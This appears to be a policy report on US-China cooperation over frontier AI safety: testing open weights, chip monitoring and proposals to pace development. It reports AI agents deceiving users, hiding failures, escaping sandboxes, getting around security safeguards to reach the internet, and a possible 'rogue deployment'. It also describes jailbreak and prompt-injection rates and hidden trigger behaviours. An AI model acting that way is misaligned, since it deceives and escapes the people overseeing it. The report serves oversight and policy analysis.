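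#### Testing published weights

A tester who has the weights can run exactly the same model as everyone else, repeat another laboratory's tests, and remove the safeguards to see what an attacker could get from the model. If DeepSeek claimed that its model refuses 95% of requests about weapons, OpenAI could check that without asking anyone.

Such tests can't show whether DeepSeek ran its own tests before release, or what more powerful models it uses internally. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, or contain a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase.

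The tests also come too late. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US Commerce Department to assess the national security risks of advanced Chinese AI systems within 72 hours of release. By then, thousands of people could have copied the weights. A Chinese developer could solve this by giving the weights to a neutral tester, such as UK AISI, a few weeks before release. Since the developer plans to release the weights anyway, it would give up less by sharing them early than Anthropic would. The developer might need official permission under China's new AI export controls, though Concordia AI does not think these will end open-weight releases.

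#### Exchanging tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, but OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most tests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but made more mistakes.

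An exchange like this can expose blind spots, because each company tends to design tests around failures it already knows about. This one didn't cover unreleased models, and each company chose which tests to run and publish. It was also commercially delicate, since at about the same time Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests.

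An exchange between OpenAI and DeepSeek would be harder to arrange, since sending a model many test questions can look like distillation. OpenAI could instead give DeepSeek its less sensitive tests to run itself. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, OpenAI could later repeat the tests to check the scores.

A Chinese tester could check a closed American model using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into. The tester puts in the questions, the developer puts in the model, and only the scores come out, so the developer can't study the questions and the tester can't copy the model. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes that protect test questions in this way. Both sides would still have to trust the hardware, and the tester would need proof that the model in the enclave was the one customers use.

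#### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators can examine models that a company has not released. *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR, an American non-profit, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR private information, including about how they used these models themselves. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without any human knowing.

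That conclusion is unflattering to the companies, so an evaluator can evidently criticise companies it depends on for access. But METR could assess only what the companies showed it during a limited period. All four companies are American, and a Chinese developer has no particular reason to trust an American evaluator.

American and Chinese evaluators could each examine companies in their own country, using the same questions and publishing the answers in the same format. For example, they might report whether a company can shut down all its agents within an hour, and whether it has practised this. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could discuss risk management with both countries, and it might also observe some of the inspections. Each side would still have to trust the other's evaluators to some extent, but it would not have to rely solely on the companies'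 own claims.

#### Monitoring computer chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than software. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain how governments could use this to enforce a limit on training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

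Under their draft, governments would first find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors in data centres would check whether companies were training new models or running existing ones. The draft would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored building.

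A rough estimate shows why the limit is so low. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training a model like DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, would take them nearly eight years. A thousand of these chips could do it in about seven weeks. The system can therefore still work if it misses a small hidden cluster, but not if it misses a medium-sized data centre.

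Counting chips can show how much computing power a company has and roughly what it uses it for, but not whether a model is safe. Better training methods can also produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well. They admit that inspections could leak sensitive information. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because built-in tamper-resistant monitoring is not ready. Companies could help by keeping good records, but only governments could run such a system across both countries.

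### What have outside tests of Chinese and Western models found?

Outside tests suggest that Claude and GPT models resist misuse better than most others, including most Chinese ones. The best Western models also have more dangerous skills, and models from both countries sometimes deceive people or break out of the limits set for them.

#### Resistance to misuse

The broadest comparison comes from Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which covers 15 Western and Chinese developers. It runs existing sets of test questions on their models, gives each model one score for dangerous abilities and another for safety, and combines the two into a risk index. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. On a test of 31 kinds of jailbreak, only 40% of the models scored above 80, and only the Claude and GPT families did so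 consistently.

CAISI found a much larger gap between the countries when it tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 in 2025. According to Knight and Singer, standard jailbreaks got harmful answers from the model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American models. It was also 12 times as likely to accept malicious instructions. An attacker can hide such instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads, for example to make the agent send out the user's passwords.

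These results for Chinese models can change. Concordia AI found that the risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had risen and then fallen for cyber, biological and chemical risks, while xAI's Grok had become much riskier on loss of control. In late 2026 the Chinese company Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found substantial improvements, with results close or equal to those of leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun, an AI safety company, benefits from interest in such tests, and the state newspaper's report gives no scores.

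Comparisons between open and closed models can also be unfair. A closed model may come with filters that block dangerous requests, while a tester who downloads an open-weight model gets only the model. That difference matters when judging the danger to the public, because an attacker can also download the open model without filters. But testers who want to judge how carefully each developer trained its model should switch off any filters first.

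#### Dangerous skills

Testers also measure abilities, because a model that refuses nothing is still fairly harmless if it can't do much. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023. In 2025, the best models began to complete tasks that normally require at least ten years of experience. Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models in the simulated network attack of July 2026.

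A Chinese model half a year behind the frontier can still help an attacker. CNAS argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. Concordia AI found in 2025 that four models were better than human experts at finding mistakes in biological procedures. In one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

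#### Deception and escape

Some of the risks that American developers describe have already appeared in Chinese AI, although Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered in 2026 whether it was advanced enough to encounter them. The American company Frontier Security found that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cyber test, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Chinese agents had also deceived users, evaded restrictions and hidden their failures in tests, according to a Reuters report cited by The Indian Express. Fangcun observed that DeepSeek 4.1 sometimes put finishing a task above following the rules it was given.

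Western models have similar problems, as METR's findings and the attack on Hugging Face show. In Concordia AI's test of honesty, only four models from any country scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Shanghai AI Laboratory found in its 2025 tests that no model had crossed a red line, but several showed warning signs of deception. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) updated the laboratory's assessment in February 2026. Western and Chinese developers could therefore learn from each other's failures in this area, even if one side's models are less capable.

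#### How far can the testers be trusted?

CAISI is part of the US government, so its harsh results for DeepSeek deserve some suspicion. UK AISI is further removed from that government, but it works closely with CAISI and relies on American companies for early access to their models. Concordia AI, in Beijing, needs good relations with Chinese officials and companies.

Concordia AI's results are particularly valuable because it had no obvious reason to favour American companies, but it found that Claude and GPT models were the hardest to misuse. That supports the direction of CAISI's finding, though not the exact size of the gap. However, Concordia AI relies on existing tests, and developers may have trained their models on some of the questions.

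Testers could settle many of these doubts by running the same tests on the same models. UK AISI, CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could all start with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the same DeepSeek model. Both companies publish the weights of these models, so no tester would need a rival to give it access.

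## Could developers in both countries agree to slow down?

Agreeing to slow down is the most demanding form of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their development in 2026, but there is no public sign that any Chinese developer would join them. American developers could probably slow down for a few months without Chinese agreement and still keep their lead, but a slowdown of several years would give Chinese developers time to overtake them.

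### What have people proposed?

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause part of their work if a model fails. The developer of that model would notify the others, which would pause similar work. They would then study the danger, add safeguards and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, use the same auditor or follow a law that required it.

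Under this scheme, OpenAI would have alerted its rivals in July 2026 as soon as it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Every developer with similar agents would have stopped work on them until it understood the cause. Instead, OpenAI acted alone. By 18 August it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It had no known channel for asking Chinese developers to do the same.

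Employees of American developers took up the idea of a joint slowdown within days of learning about the attack. On 28 July, 1,134 of them, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324 and listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

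The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that no company or country can slow down alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

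On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to start slowing down. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

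1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

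Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability, but he doesn't want to halt training. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers that now concern him.

His plan gives Chinese developers no direct role, since the second step is for companies in democracies and the third is for governments. He also wants to keep the American lead through limits on chip exports and stronger action against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A Chinese developer could therefore read the plan as a request to slow down while staying behind.

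### How did other American developers respond?

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a common slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

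OpenAI has paused the most work so far. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Later that month it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems, and did not make the pauses conditional on what its rivals did.

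Anthropic announced two measures on 30 November without citing any incident. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. There is no public sign of comparable measures at Google or xAI.

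Anthropic's measures are small. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime and the later training run can use the results. He estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they suggest that slowing the use of AI in research matters more than postponing one training run.

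The outside evaluators have also had less access than Amodei first described. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have found it hard to give outsiders full access while protecting their trade secrets. This is a bad sign for a cross-border agreement, because a Chinese company would have even more reason to keep secrets from an evaluator that American companies trusted.

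#### Law or agreement between companies?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants the US government to set the pace of AI development by law. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Government agencies could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

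OpenAI prefers common limits that developers agree on. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. They complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

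An American law could slow down every American developer without needing them to agree, but it couldn't stop DeepSeek from training a model in China. A limit agreed between companies, which is OpenAI's approach, could include DeepSeek from the start if both governments allowed it, but it would be much harder to enforce than a law.

### Could developers measure a common limit?

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a unit for such limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which also falls as predictions improve.

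| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cyber security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | More new abilities, of a kind OpenAI can't predict |

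If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the model went from choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a certain value until they reach a milestone in monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He did not name a first limit or a date (do Rosario, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, 2026).

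Perplexity does not reflect much of the progress since 2023. As thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the improvement came from teaching models to reason and from other training after the first stage. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that improvement. A workable limit would have to combine perplexity with direct tests of what a finished model can do.

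Comparing companies is also difficult because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI's test uses its own internal code, which outsiders can't inspect, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). However, Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models on the same test, close to the score of the model on which OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). OpenAI could also test many Chinese models without their developers' help, because it needs only the published weights. It would find out that a developer had crossed the limit only afterwards, but it could learn how far Chinese developers were from it.

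Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, welcomed Pachocki's proposal, and Amodei called the metric a step towards a common measure, but neither has accepted a particular limit.

### How has China responded?

China's official reply to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). But he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, and he rejected that claim more clearly than he rejected slower development. China's other official statements are no more encouraging. Hajdari reports that in July, Xi urged countries to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

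Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times suspect a commercial motive. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, thinks the leading companies want to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University adds that large companies can afford stricter tests and audits more easily than newcomers can. Some Americans, including David Sacks, suspect the same motive. Amodei published his essay the day after news of Anthropic's plan to sell shares, and Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years.

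Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. It announced its training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, so the delay can't have helped to sell them. But a short delay is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a market lead, and it doesn't address the complaint about American dominance. In an earlier paper on AI in 2028, Anthropic called for democracies to secure a "commanding lead" over China. A Chinese developer could believe that Amodei fears AI and still conclude that he would oppose any slowdown in which China caught up.

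NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that a DeepSeek engineer who worked on the company's V4.1 models rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. One engineer can't speak for DeepSeek, but many users of open-weight models probably share his concern. His objection is to two companies controlling access to AI, and it doesn't address the dangers of the technology. A limit that let developers publish any model below it would partly meet his objection.

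#### Do 16 new models show that China won't slow down?

Chinese developers released 16 models in September 2026, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Nikkei Asia presented this as a sign that they had little interest in pacing. The number shows at least that they did not hold back releases after Amodei's appeal.

The release of these 16 models is much weaker evidence of how their developers would respond to an actual offer. A developer has to plan and train a model long before releasing it, so most of the 16 must have been nearly ready when Amodei published his essay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month and still endorsed pacing afterwards. The count also treats a small update and a new frontier model alike, so it cannot show how fast capabilities grew. It is also unclear whether 16 is unusual for one month. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models at nine Chinese companies since 2021, or about 12 a month,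 although it counted every size and version separately.

#### Does anyone in China support pacing?

No Chinese developer appears to have endorsed Amodei's plan or OpenAI's common limits. Zhang Peng of Z.ai came closest by signing the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. A ban goes further than pacing, but he may consider superintelligence distant. The Chinese scientists who supported red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety accepted that some systems are too dangerous to build, but they did so before the current proposals and without committing any company.

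Officials could find out more by asking each other. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to begin discussing pacing in their September talks. Afterwards, the governments announced an incident channel and a further dialogue but did not mention pacing.

### Does a slowdown need Chinese agreement?

Many people assume that if American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would continue at the same speed and take the lead. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk disputes this. It argues that Chinese developers move quickly partly because they have American models to follow, much as a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. It calls this "drafting". Distillation is one form of it. Another is waiting a few months to buy training data that American companies first bought at a much higher price. The estimate has four steps:

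1. Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones.
2. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates from past trends that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. IFP estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 of these months. It relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with training smaller models on R1's answers.
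4. Other forms of drafting probably add a little, so Chinese developers would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow.

#### Limits on computing power

A limit on computing power would reduce American developers' lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would lose all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress.

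IFP's numbers allow a rough check. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months. The table assumes that Chinese computing power stays the same. Its last two columns differ in how much Chinese developers gain by drafting when they are closer behind.

| Computing power American developers keep | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting always wins back 6.5 months | Lead if drafting wins back half |
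|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds for a moderate limit but is doubtful for a severe one. The last column may be more realistic, because a developer that has nearly caught up has less left to copy.

#### Release delays

Suppose American developers finish a model in January but delay its release until July to test it for longer. Chinese developers would then have to wait six more months before they could distil it. They could still make progress on their own, but ChinaTalk expects they would lose about as much time as the Americans did. The gap between the best public models would stay roughly the same, and the gap between the models each side has in its laboratories might grow.

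However, a release delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, so it isn't pacing. It gives a developer more time to protect the public from misuse, but does little about AI agents that escape while the company is still testing them. The attack on Hugging Face came from that kind of testing. A delay would also have to cover customer access through the developer's servers, because distillers use the same route.

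#### How reliable are these estimates?

The 13-month figure is extrapolated from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over much of that work, the past relationship between computing power and progress may no longer hold. American developers, with more chips to run automated researchers, might then pull further ahead. But Pachocki expects that AI could soon find simple improvements to training that people have missed for years. A simple idea can leak in a conversation, and a rival could use it without 16 times as many chips.

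The estimate for drafting is even less certain. It fits the observed gap (13 minus 6.5 is 6.5), but there is little evidence about distillation, and most of it is old. American developers have also got better at preventing it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If this lasts, Chinese developers will fall further behind even without a slowdown, and release delays will hold them back less. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. A model that writes software still has to show its customers the code and many of its actions, which rivals can copy.

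ChinaTalk also suspects that the true gap is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Its estimate of six to seven months doesn't include the extra two months. However, a slowdown would give Chinese chip makers more time to improve, and Beijing might respond by giving its developers more money and computing power.

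#### How much time would safety need?

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. His argument holds even if ChinaTalk is right. If Chinese developers would be 14 months behind without American work to follow, they would still catch up long before a five-year slowdown ended.

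If American developers stopped improving their models today, Chinese developers could still learn from everything already released, and would probably catch up in six months to a little over a year. A complete stop lasting the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would therefore use up most or all of the American lead. A partial slowdown would use up less of it, especially if slower American progress also slowed Chinese developers.

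Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume as slowly as possible if China insisted on racing. The pause would reduce the lead that gives American negotiators their leverage, but it would also address the complaint in Global Times that Anthropic and OpenAI ask others to slow down while they speed up their own work.

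Lifland estimates that the measures under discussion in the United States would slow American developers by much less than their lead over Chinese developers. Even a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model would delay fully automated AI research by only about two months. American developers can adopt such measures now without China's agreement. If they conclude that they need a delay of several years, they will need Chinese developers to slow down too.

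### What would an agreement have to settle?

An agreement between American and Chinese developers would need at least the four elements in the table, as well as permission from both governments and protection from competition law.

| Element | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable limit | OpenAI's perplexity figures and proposals to limit computing power | An agreed level, and tests that are fair to every developer |
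| Detection of cheating | Outside evaluators at some American companies; tests of published weights | Similar access to unreleased Chinese models, or reliable monitoring of chips |
| Exit rule | Pachocki's idea of a monitoring milestone | Someone both sides trust to decide when developers have reached it, and a rule for leaving if another company cheats |
| Treatment of the company behind | No agreed rule | A limit that neither freezes the American lead nor lets a rival overtake unseen |

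An exit rule makes an agreement safe to join. Developers in each country would want the right to resume quickly if a company in the other crossed the limit. But if leaving is too easy, a false alarm could restart the race. The agreement could require a company to show the others its evidence of a violation and wait a few weeks before resuming, as long as cheating for that long wouldn't bring a decisive advantage.

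Deciding how to treat the company that is behind is harder, because the two simplest rules favour opposite sides. If every developer stopped for a year, the Americans would keep their lead of about half a year. Chinese developers would have good reason to see this as the trap that Global Times describes. If all developers instead agreed to the same capability limit, the Americans would reach it first and have to wait while the Chinese caught up. Amodei, who wants democracies to stay ahead, would probably object.

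A common maximum is still more likely to attract Chinese companies. If it were set six months beyond the best American models, a Chinese developer half a year behind could sign and continue at full speed for about a year. The chip makers did something similar when they gave Korean and Taiwanese companies later baselines. American developers would lose their lead only if reaching the safety milestone took long enough for their rivals to reach the maximum too. In return, those rivals would agree not to exceed it, though American developers would need good enough inspections to trust that rivals were complying.
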